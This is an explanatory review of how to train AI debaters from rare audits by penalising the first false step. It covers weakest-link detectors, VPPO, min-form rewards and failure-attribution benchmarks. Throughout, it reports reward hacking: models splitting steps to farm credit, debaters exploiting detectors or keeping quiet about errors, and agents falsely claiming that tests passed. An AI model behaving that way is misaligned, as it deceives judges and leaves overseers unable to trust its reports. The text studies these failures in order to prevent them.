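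Checks should be closer together around steps that blur the evidence more. The best schedule starts at the beginning and places each check as late as possible while keeping the sum of ln(1/η) over the steps between checks below ln(nΔ²), again ignoring ε.

An auditor who reads an argument from the start can provide these checks with almost no extra work by noting at steps 15, 30 and 45 whether everything so far is sound. A load test can't provide them because it tests only the conclusion. If auditors can check the opening part of an argument separately, they don't need statistics to locate its first flaw. They can find the first flaw among 60 steps in at most six checks by halving the range of steps that could contain it each time.

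### When one false step ruins the argument

The theorem about sums does not apply to an argument that needs every one of its steps. If each of 100 steps is sound with a probability of 99%, and errors are independent, the expected number of sound steps is 99. The probability that all of them are sound is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

A trainer who adds up step scores would give 99 points out of 100 to an argument with one fatal error, and padding would raise the score further. Emadi looked for this problem in 50 solutions by a language model to grade-school problems. Eight had a wrong answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed an automatic check. In six of those eight, every step passed, so the result shows the weakness of that check as much as the danger of adding up scores.

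Rewarding only fully sound arguments is harder to learn from than rewarding the number of sound steps. If each of H steps is sound with probability p, the expected number of sound steps is Hp and the probability of a fully sound argument is p^H. A small improvement in p raises that probability by only p^(H−1) times as much as it raises the expected number. With p = 0.95 and 100 steps, that factor is 0.006, so a model that usually makes at least one mistake learns almost nothing from avoiding a single mistake. Emadi proposes starting with the reward for the number of sound steps and gradually shifting weight to the reward for fully sound arguments as the model improves, though the experiments don't test this schedule.

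Ren and Xie prove that, under the all-correct objective, the number of transcripts needed by any learner given only verdicts can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their construction works like a combination lock. Each of H steps has two options, and the argument succeeds only if every choice is right. The choices in the transcripts are random, so they cover every option well, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. But almost every transcript fails, and each failure rules out only one of the 2^H combinations. With 20 steps, a learner needs more than 260,000 transcripts to guarantee an expected success rate within an eighth of the best. A single transcript with every step correctly labeled would reveal the whole combination.

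This is a worst case, and the audited debates are close to the opposite. Nine in ten of Alice's debates are sound, and learning that a debate is sound clears all its claims at once. Ren and Xie show that the required number of transcripts grows only polynomially for certain objectives if two coefficients stay small. One measures how strongly a change in the step rewards shows up in the outcome. In the lock, a change at one step is visible only when the other 19 choices are right, whereas one false claim in an otherwise sound debate always changes the verdict. Verdicts are much more informative about a good debater's occasional mistakes than about the many mistakes of a bad one, who may need step labels to make any progress.

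### The weakest link

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) builds the all-correct rule into the model that assigns blame. The approach comes from multiple-instance learning, where each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is. Researchers use this to find diseased tissue in microscope images when only the whole slide has a label.

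Here the bag is a transcript, and the items are its prefixes: the text through step 1, through step 2, and so on. A prefix is faulty if it contains an error, so every longer prefix is faulty too. The transcript is faulty if any prefix is. A model gives each prefix a probability p of being faulty, and the first prefix it flags ends with the flawed step. In the bridge debate, the prefixes ending before "355" are clean and those that include it are faulty.

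Training the model on verdicts requires combining the prefix probabilities into a single prediction for the transcript. Taking the maximum, the obvious choice, lets a model predict every verdict perfectly by judging the last prefix, which is the entire transcript, and giving all the others a probability of zero. When Jia, Fang and colleagues tried the maximum, the predicted probability stayed near zero through most of each faulty solution and jumped at the last step. The model's ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed.

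Their solution is a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

T is the number of prefixes, and the temperature α sets how strongly the average favours the suspicious ones. As α approaches zero, the formula becomes the maximum, and for very large α it becomes a plain average.

In a ten-step argument whose fourth step is false, with α = 1, a model that flags only the last prefix predicts a flaw with probability 23%. A model that correctly flags the last seven predicts it with probability 86%, so training favours the correct answer. But a model that flags all ten prefixes predicts the flaw with certainty, so training on this debate alone would favour it even more. Sound debates that begin the same way should prevent this, because flagging their openings makes the predictions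 for them worse.

The consistency theorem depends on this. It assumes that there is a number M such that, for any set of clean prefixes, faulty transcripts containing one of them are at most M times as common as sound transcripts containing one. Under this assumption, if α is small enough, only the true labels minimize the expected loss, ignoring prefixes that never occur. Any sequence of models whose expected loss approaches the minimum then converges to those labels.

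How small α must be depends on how often a sound step is followed by a flawed one. In the ten-step example, flagging the three clean prefixes lowers the loss once faulty continuations outnumber sound ones by about five to one at α = 1, or about 1,400 to one at α = 0.2. If Alice follows her stress calculation with "355" in 60% of debates and otherwise argues soundly, the ratio is 1.5 and either value works. If she writes "355" in 99% of them, the ratio is 99 and setting α = 1 would flag the correct calculation. If she always writes it, no α helps, because the calculation can't be distinguished from the false figure using verdicts alone.

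The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimum, so it doesn't establish how many verdicts are needed or whether training will find the minimum. Without an adjustment, training tends to reinforce an early guess about which prefix is faulty, because a higher probability brings a higher weight. The researchers therefore hold the weights fixed while computing each update, which raised the average error-location score from 62.5 to 64.3 in one comparison.

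The main experiments used 445,000 mathematics solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The test was ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the new method averaged 37.6 and the best of five earlier methods averaged 30.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40.2 and 38.1. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, which are based on Monte Carlo step scores, averaged only 27.8 and 30.8 with the larger model.

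The larger model did much worse on harder problems. It found the first error in 51.2% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems, but in only 11.3% of those to the hardest competition problems, where two of the earlier methods had higher F1 scores. Models that draw on more than verdicts can do considerably better. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove misleading Monte Carlo results, and their 7-billion-parameter scorer averaged 57.4 on the same benchmark.

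The quality of the verdicts seems to make a large difference too. To avoid the noise in final answers, Jia, Fang and colleagues also took 30,000 solutions that people had checked step by step and told a 4-billion-parameter model only whether each contained any error. The model scored 64.3, close to its score with all the step labels. The base model was also different, so the gain can't all be due to cleaner verdicts. But a thorough audit gives these cleaner verdicts, which is encouraging. The method also tolerated some missed flaws. When the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labelled "correct", the score fell only to 62.0.

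They didn't quite infer the flawed step from verdicts alone, however, because they chose α by comparing scores on ProcessBench's MATH problems, which have step labels. The best value was 1.0 in the main experiments, 0.2 with the human-checked solutions and 0.03 on questions from 14 fields such as law and physics. A debate trainer would need at least a few hundred flaws with known locations to choose α the same way.

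### Rare flaws and changing debaters

Half of the 30,000 human-checked solutions were faulty. If 1% of debates are audited and one debate in ten is flawed, collecting 15,000 flawed verdicts would take 15 million debates. 10,000 debates would yield only ten flawed verdicts, and nobody appears to have tested the weakest-link method with so few.

False alarms are also a serious problem when flaws are rare. On the questions from 14 fields, the trained model named the first error in 75.6% of faulty arguments but passed only 33.1% of the sound ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 debates were flawed, a detector with those error rates would flag about 6,000 sound debates, so at most one flagged debate in seven would contain a flaw. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more flaws. The model with all the step labels passed only 36.4% of sound arguments, so relying on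 verdicts alone is not the main cause of the false alarms.

Debates also vary more than school mathematics. Alice may argue about steel in one debate and vaccine storage in the next, and most of her factual claims will occur only once, so the verdicts can't clear them by repetition. Verdicts can teach a model that a kind of statement, such as a precise material strength without a source, is often false, but that would count against "235" as much as "355". The theoretical limits don't account for what language models know before seeing any verdict. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a model to find the first error in mathematics solutions without step labels or verdicts, using only the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to marks for "correct" and "incorrect". It was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than asking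 the same language model to judge each solution separately. Such prior knowledge should help with a faulty calculation, but it won't help with the strength of a particular batch of steel if the only record is the mill's certificate.

Alice's corrections cause a smaller problem. The weakest-link method assumes that a faulty prefix stays faulty, but this is false if she withdraws the figure in turn 5 and the auditors forgive withdrawn claims. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest removing retracted statements before scoring each prefix, but they have not tried it. Auditors can avoid the problem by counting withdrawn claims too, but that again removes the reward for a correction.

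The most serious difference is that the debaters change in response to the detector, whereas the theorems about sums and fading evidence assume that one fixed model wrote all the transcripts. Alice can learn to exploit the detector, as she could any learned predictor, by making kinds of false claims that never appeared in the audited debates. The coverage coefficient then has no upper limit, which makes the guarantee for totals meaningless. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a version of this in mathematics, where a model quickly learned to exploit a scorer trained on human step labels when they used it as the reward. Their unsupervised scorer resisted exploitation better but did not prevent it entirely.

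The detector can be retrained on fresh verdicts, and the weakest-link method suits this because it needs no replays. But auditing 1% of debates finds a flawed one only about once every two training steps, and Alice's habits can change much faster than that.

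## Does penalising only from the first false step work?

If an auditor reports that the figure of 355 megapascals in turn 3 is false, the trainer can penalise only what Alice wrote from that figure onward. Researchers have tried this on mathematics problems, where it works slightly better than penalising the whole solution.

The labels come from earlier work on checking solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to read a language model's solutions to school maths problems and mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step the model would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. Every step before the mark was labelled correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers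 alone, 12.4% of its correct solutions still contained a bad step. The figure was 3.8% when the model first learned to imitate human solutions and then learned from a process reward model. It was 5.5% when the model skipped the imitation and learned from a reward model trained only on final answers. The raters often disagreed, so all three figures are rough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released them as PRM800K. They used their process reward model to pick the best of 100 solutions to each question from a set of recent science and mathematics exams. Its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. But they did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether step labels help in reinforcement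 learning.

### Why labels stop at the first error

The labellers in Lightman et al. also stopped at the first mistake, partly to save work. Without an answer key, finding the first mistake in a solution takes the same effort as deciding whether the solution is correct. This is also true for an auditor who reads Alice's argument from the start.

The other reason is that "correct" becomes ambiguous after an error. Suppose Alice follows her false figure with "240 is well below 355, which leaves a margin of 115". The subtraction is right, but the margin doesn't exist because it was calculated from the false figure. For this reason, Jia and colleagues label prefixes instead of single steps, and Gadetsky and colleagues record only the position of the first error.

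An error is harder to define in a debate than in a calculation, because debaters introduce new facts. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, call a step valid if it is derivable from the initial facts and the steps before it. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar test, prompting a model to name the first step it cannot justify from the problem and the steps it has already verified. Both tests suit a calculation, but the true figure for the steel would fail them along with the false one, because nothing earlier in the debate establishes either. Auditors have to judge new facts by outside evidence, such as the mill's certificate.

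### Sparing the correct beginning

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions by a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct part averaged 34% of the steps. Continuing from such correct beginnings solved 8 of 30 competition problems on which all 32 ordinary attempts had failed. This comparison overstates how much the beginnings helped, since the researchers tried 32 continuations of each one, or up to 1,024 further attempts per problem. Still, penalising the correct steps along with the error clearly wastes some useful reasoning.

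Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), has the model number its steps. If the final answer is wrong, a process reward model scores each step, and the first step scoring below 0.8 counts as the first error. The researchers chose this threshold using solutions in which people had marked the errors. They preferred a threshold that marks errors too early over one that marks them too late, because a late mark rewards a false step, while an early one only leaves some correct steps in the penalised part.

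Each token then gets a value:

$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if solution } i \text{ is correct}\\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and token } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rewarded prefix is all or most of the text before the first error, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The advantage is this value minus the group's average:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=A_{i,t}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bar A_j$$

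where G is the number of attempts at the problem and the bar denotes the average over the tokens of attempt j.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and the rewarded correct beginning makes up 34% of each failed one. The group's average is 0.27. Tokens in the successful attempt get +0.73, those in the correct beginnings get +0.23, and those from the first error onwards get −0.27. If all eight attempts fail, the correct beginnings get +0.33 and the rest −0.17, while ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal. But if four attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.59 and the correct beginnings get −0.09. They are penalised whenever more than about 40% of the attempts succeed. Liu and colleagues raised these negative values to zero for the most capable of their three models.

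The table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, of VPPO, GRPO and a blended method on eight mathematics benchmarks. The blended method averages the step scores, mixes that average with the reward for the final answer, and applies the result to every token.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Blended scores | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
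| 8 billion parameters, base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO came out ahead each time, by 1.4 to 1.9 points, so the benefit looks real but small. Part of the gain comes from dropping the division by the standard deviation, which also helps GRPO. About two thirds of the larger model's gain comes from one competition, where its score rose from 5.4 to 12.9.

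The blended method did worse than using no step scores at all. The raw scores may have been poor, or spreading them over the whole solution may have wasted them. The comparison doesn't show which, but either would be a reason to be wary of combining an auditor's findings into one number.

In theory the benefit could be much larger. Liu and colleagues consider a problem like the combination lock described earlier, with H steps and only one correct path. The expected number of attempts grows at least as fast as 2^H/H when only the final answer is rewarded, but roughly in proportion to H with first-error labels. The proof assumes the labels are always right.

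### Smaller and smaller steps

The simplest version of VPPO rewarded every token before the first error, which the model learned to exploit by dividing its work into very short steps. For one problem about inverse functions, it wrote 26 steps, including "We are given that" followed by a fact from the question, while a model trained with the revised rule wrote four.

Splitting a flawed passage into smaller steps can raise its total advantage, because the process reward model marks whole steps. Suppose a passage of 40 tokens has its error in the last ten, and take the advantages from the example with one success. If the passage is written as one step, all 40 tokens get −0.27, for a total of about −11. If it is written as four steps of ten tokens, the first 30 tokens get +0.23 each and the last ten get −0.27 each, for a total of about +4, so training reinforces most of the passage even though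 the mistake is the same.

Liu and colleagues responded by not rewarding the last tokens of the correct beginning. If the trainer excludes the last 20, the split passage totals −6 and is no longer worth writing. In their experiments, excluding as many tokens as the question contained kept the number of steps stable and raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's average from 34.4% to 35.4%. Excluding a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and excluding a tenth of the solution's length gave 34.5%. They acknowledge that the method still depends on the model's own step markers and that the best number of tokens to exclude may differ in other settings.

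Average accuracy was almost the same for values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, lower than with ordinary GRPO. At that value, a good start earns nearly as much reward as a correct answer. Models can also exploit partial credit by repeating an early step that earns it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a scorer that detects such loops and deducts 0.3 points.

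Debaters have more room for all of this because they can divide an argument into any number of claims. If correct claims earned a bonus, Alice could precede her false figure with "The girders are steel", "A mill made the steel" and "Mills test what they sell". Each of these true statements would earn the bonus, and together they would make the figure seem better supported. Trimming would help only until she learned to add more filler before the figure.

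It seems better not to give the bonus. VPPO needs it because a failed solution otherwise gets no reward, but Alice already gets one from the judge. The audit can penalise her false claim and leave the true ones alone. Splitting off the true parts of a sentence then only protects words that deserved no penalty. Splitting could still help Alice, as the truisms did earlier, if auditors counted her claims and penalised her for the share that were false.

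### Judging an argument by its worst step

A trainer who has a score for every step must decide how to combine them. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding its score to those of all the later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this addition is the main reason models learn to exploit process reward models. Their min-form rule uses the lowest remaining score instead:

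$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Here r is the score of a step, n is the number of steps and w is the position of the worst step. The implementation approximates this by giving low scores much more weight than high ones.

Say a process reward model gives Alice's turns 1, 3 and 5 scores of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9. Treating each turn as one step, and before subtracting any average, the rules value them as follows:

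| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of remaining scores | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, with three truisms added after turn 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Min-form rule, with or without the truisms | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| VPPO, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the step rewards gives the false figure a positive value, and a few truisms can make that value high. The min-form rule prevents this, but it also penalises the correct stress calculation in turn 1. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one. VPPO does not penalise those earlier steps. Under the min-form rule, the penalty on turn 1 would cancel out only over many debates.

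In the experiments, the sum rule made training collapse at step 25. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The sum rule rewards a model for planning at length and penalises its attempts to solve the problem, so it learns to do only the planning. With the min-form rule, training was stable for 200 steps and the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when trained on the answer key.

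This run failed too, at step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these replies high scores with no information about whether a solution would follow. Supplying the correct answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, although nearly all of the improvement over the answer-key run came from one benchmark. Real audits could serve the same purpose, but auditing a tenth of the problems would be ten times the audit rate in the bridge example.

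Cheng and colleagues also found the opposite of step inflation. When they subtracted an average calculated per step, solutions with more steps were at a disadvantage, and the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. Whether a model splits or merges its claims evidently depends on how the score is calculated.

Under the min-form rule, Alice gains nothing by adding truisms, but the rule discourages detail as much as the original penalty did, since an extra claim can only lower the minimum.

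A rule based on probabilities avoids rewarding either splitting or merging. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h, the probability that a step is the first error if everything before it is sound. The step's reward is

$$r_t=\log(1-h_t)$$

and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is sound. If a sentence contains two assertions that are each sound with a probability of 0.9, it earns log 0.81. Splitting it in two earns log 0.9 twice, which is the same. A truism earns about zero. This holds only if the estimates are consistent, and Alice would be rewarded for finding places where they aren't.

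In training without an answer key, Zhang and colleagues' method beat their own run of the min-form method on five of six benchmarks. It also stayed stable, while ordinary process reward models led to long, repetitive solutions whose reward rose as their accuracy fell. But on one 30-problem competition, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 43.3% without the answer key and 33.3% with it, so single results deserve little weight.

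### Hard cases in the bridge debate

Suppose half of Alice's words come before the false figure, and the trainer deducts 100 points from every word from the false figure onward. If the trainer still subtracts the average score over her eight attempts, five of which use the false figure and win, that average is −5.6. The correct stress calculation in the audited debate then gets +6.6, and so does "355" in the four winning debates that nobody audited, so words are rewarded for escaping the penalty. The trainer can prevent this by subtracting only the average of the judge's rewards, which is 0.6, and applying the penalty afterwards. In the audited debate, the calculation then gets +0.4 and the false figure gets −99.6.

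Turn 5 still gets −99.6 for a true statement about rust. Penalising every step after the first error is a reasonable shortcut in a mathematics solution, where most later steps build on the error, but later turns in a debate often don't. The auditor should therefore mark where the false claim ends and which later claims depend on it.

Even claims that depend on the false step arguably deserve no penalty. Given the figure of 355, a margin of 115 is the right conclusion. Training adjusts what Alice writes after the text so far, so penalising the subtraction would teach her to reason badly from her own premises. Once the false figure is in the transcript, she will lose the 100 points in an audit whatever she writes next, so the true advantage of the subtraction is zero. A process reward model, however, needs to detect that the argument is now unsound. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues,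 2025) labels a step as incorrect if it builds on a mistake, and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. Those labels are useful for spotting unsound reasoning, but a trainer shouldn't turn each "incorrect" label into a separate penalty.

Labels that stop at the first error do the most harm when a debater retracts a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of those without a mistake, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those with a corrected mistake. A trainer who used such scores would discourage Alice from admitting that the steel withstands only 235.

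Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, let a step repair an argument as well as break it. If p is the probability that the argument is sound so far, then

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,c_t$$

where b is the probability that step t breaks a sound argument and c the probability that it repairs an unsound one. If Alice's false figure has b = 0.9, then p drops from 1 to 0.1. A retraction with c = 0.8 and b = 0 brings it back to 0.82. When the researchers set c to zero throughout, average accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 65.4% to 63.2%. Ordinary GRPO reached 63.0%, and the full method's whole advantage over it comes from the AIME competition, so this is modest support for modelling repairs.

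The false figure should keep its label even if Alice withdraws it. Xie and colleagues have a similar rule for mathematics, which marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix it. The trainer can penalise the claim and refund part of the penalty for the retraction, but the amounts need care. At a 1% audit rate, a refund of 80 points is worth 0.8 on average, whereas conceding the point may cost Alice the debate and a full point from the judge. She would do better to keep quiet. A penalty of 300 with a refund of 150 gives the following averages:

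| What Alice does | Judge's reward | Average penalty after any refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the true figure and loses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States the false figure and wins | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Withdraws the false figure and loses | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Withdraws it but wins anyway | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Alice now does better to withdraw a false claim than to persist with it, and neither is better for her than telling the truth. The last row deters her from swaying the judge with a false claim and withdrawing it only in her closing words. Unfortunately, this scheme requires penalties three times as large as before, which add more noise.

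A debate may also contain two independent errors. Suppose last year's inspection did find serious rust, so turn 5 is false as well. An auditor who stops at "355" never discovers this. If any flawed debate receives a single penalty, a second false claim also adds nothing to Alice's penalty. Penalising each independent error separately fixes that, and if the penalties apply only to the false claims, they don't directly discourage the words that open a detailed argument. They may still make her more likely to say "comfortably strong" where she would have given a number.

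Finding the later error takes more auditing. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. One model flags a wrong step and explains the error, and a teacher model writes a replacement. The agent then continues from the corrected step, which reveals later mistakes. In a debate, the auditor could replace "355" with "235" and keep reading, although Alice's case for the bridge would already have failed. It is simpler to check claims that don't depend on the steel as they stand.

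### Learning from the auditor's explanation

An auditor's note that the mill certificate gives 235 megapascals and Alice gave 355 can provide feedback on individual words, without any decision about where steps begin and end. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. They show it the feedback on a failed attempt and train the original model, which hasn't seen the feedback, towards the resulting predictions. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes this as a reward for every possible next token. In its simplest form, the reward is

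$$r_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, z the feedback, y with the subscript < t the text so far, and v a candidate token.

Before reading the note, Alice's model gives "355" a probability of 0.6 and "235" a probability of 0.4. Suppose the note changes these to 0.02 and 0.97. The false figure, "355", then gets a reward of −3.4, and the true one, "235", gets +0.9. The stress of 240 in turn 1 was right, so its probability should hardly change and its reward should be near zero. An ordinary penalty lowers the probability of "355" without indicating what should replace it, whereas this signal also rewards "235".

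*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) works with whole answers. The model revises its answer after a critique, and training makes it more likely to give the revised answer straight away. In a debate, Alice would rewrite turn 3 after seeing the note, and the trainer would then train her to produce the new version without seeing the note.

Both methods have a weakness when the model could not have known the fact. If the certificate is the only record of the steel's strength, training Alice to write "235" without seeing the certificate teaches her to state unsupported figures that happen to be right. She would be no better informed about the next bridge, and might be more confident. The note should describe what she ought to have done, such as consult the certificate or admit that she didn't know the strength. A note that an argument is false could also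 make the model more hesitant throughout, which would bring back the pressure on style.

MiRL uses explanations to build exercises. Tian and colleagues collected 12,746 errors from 2,017 tasks and had a model sort them into types. Eight types accounted for 52.1% of the errors, and the most common was making false claims about tests, such as saying they had passed when the agent hadn't run them. Training then restarted the agent just before such an error. An attempt earned a reward only if it completed the task and a judge model confirmed that the agent had avoided that type of error in its next five steps. On new cases, the trained agent repeated the errors 43% to 57% less often. Restarting just before the error added 7.9 percentage points on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and checking for the error added 6.5.

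This suits rare audits because the trainer can use one explanation to grade many new attempts. The trainer could restart the bridge debate just before "355", have Alice write 16 versions of the sentence, and have an inexpensive model compare each with the auditor's note, all without another audit. But the note covers only the strength of the steel. Tian and colleagues had automatic tests to catch an agent that avoided one error by making another, while a debate has only the judge. Rare audits would also find very few flaws from which to identify recurring types of error. And if the auditor has blamed the wrong sentence, all 16 versions will train Alice to change something that was true.

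## How reliably can people or models find the flawed step?

Penalising a single step works only if a person, model or procedure can identify the right one. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably they do this in debates, so the evidence comes mainly from failed runs by teams of AI agents and from faulty mathematics solutions. The best recent methods find the faulty step in about half of short agent runs, a quarter of very long ones, and 70% to 80% of the mathematics solutions.

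### Failed runs by teams of agents

The usual test for agents is Who&When, a set of 184 transcripts that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In each transcript, a team of language models failed to answer a practical question that required tools such as a web browser. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team for that one question, and the run has at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. A step here is everything one agent does before the next acts, so it is closer to a debate turn than to a single claim.

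The locator has to name the decisive error, which is the earliest action whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts each labelled a third of the transcripts to establish the right answers. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per transcript. At that speed, labelling the ten flawed debates that auditors find among 10,000 would take less than five hours. Finding the flawed step by hand is therefore practical for audited debates, at least if they are no harder to read than these transcripts.

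Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

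The all-at-once method named the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, but found the right step in only 8.7%. The step-by-step method found the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would find it in 11.6%, so step-by-step was hardly better than chance and all-at-once was worse. These figures are averages across short and long transcripts, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the question. On transcripts of 93 steps or more, all three methods scored close to zero.

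Debate has one advantage here because the auditor knows that the flaw is in Alice's argument, so the locator can ignore Bob's turns. When the researchers used the all-at-once method to pick an agent and then ran the step-by-step method on only that agent's steps, accuracy on the long transcripts rose from 7.9% to 12.3%.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When with prompting alone. GPT-5.6 Terra found the faulty step in 52.4% of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones. The second figure seems to be 11 of 28 transcripts, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

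The same study trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score each step from a model's internal activations. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short transcripts, while the same model found it in only 14.3% with the best of three prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about a failure than their answers express, which may well be true. But the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none, so some of the gap could come from what the probe learned about the labels, such as where in a transcript the labelled step tends to be.

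Another approach is to show the model selected steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps by working backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and any distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. With GLM-5.3-Flash, this method found the faulty step in 46.7% of all 184 transcripts, compared with 9.8% for all-at-once. The model had the correct answer to each question, which a debate auditor may not have. It did not have the answers on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 transcripts that average 156 steps. There, the method found the exact step in 23.6% of transcripts and came within five steps of it in 36.2%.

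Training a model to find the faulty step, using labelled failures, can help more. The small network in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the faulty step in 63.3% of a different set of failed runs, compared with 32.7% for the best prompted model. Rare audits would supply very few labels.

### Failures without a decisive step

A locator can score well on agent transcripts without identifying what went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared locators with rules that use only a step's position. In three sets of failed customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up without finishing the task and, by convention, the failure label goes on the step where the agent gave up.

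When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 such failures, only 66 had a step after which success was no longer possible. On failures of that kind, the position rules did little better than chance. In another collection, 81% of the transcripts contained more than one marked error, and the average was four. People and models can't locate the flawed step very accurately if there is no single flawed step to find.

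Position matters less on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of the short transcripts, and always naming the last is right in 12% of the long ones. With GPT-4o, none of the three basic methods scored above 8.8% on the long transcripts, which is worse than always naming the last step. The 2026 results are well above those of both rules.

The Who&When definition of a decisive error also fits debates badly. If Alice corrected "355" to "235" in turn 3, her argument would still fail because the bridge isn't safe, so her argument contains no decisive error under this definition. The earliest false step is a better target for an audit penalty, and it is also what researchers look for in mathematics.

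### Why mathematics is easier

Locators do better on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which humans have labelled the first error. Gan and colleagues, whose scorer allows for repairs, reached an F1 score of 65.8 with a 4-billion-parameter model. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for its own 14-billion-parameter model. It also lists 87.9 for o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, so a model can score well without specialised training. Today's largest models probably score higher.

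F1 also counts how often a locator accepts a correct solution, which matters less if an auditor has already established that the transcript is flawed. The table therefore gives the percentage of faulty solutions in which the locator finds the first error. It also shows how often the first three people to label a faulty solution agreed on where the error was, according to *ProcessBench* (2024).

| Source of the problems | First three people agreed | GPRM, 14 billion parameters | o1-mini |
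|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7 | 62.3 | 88.9 |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| Omni-MATH (hardest) | 47.8 | 72.5 | 74.8 |

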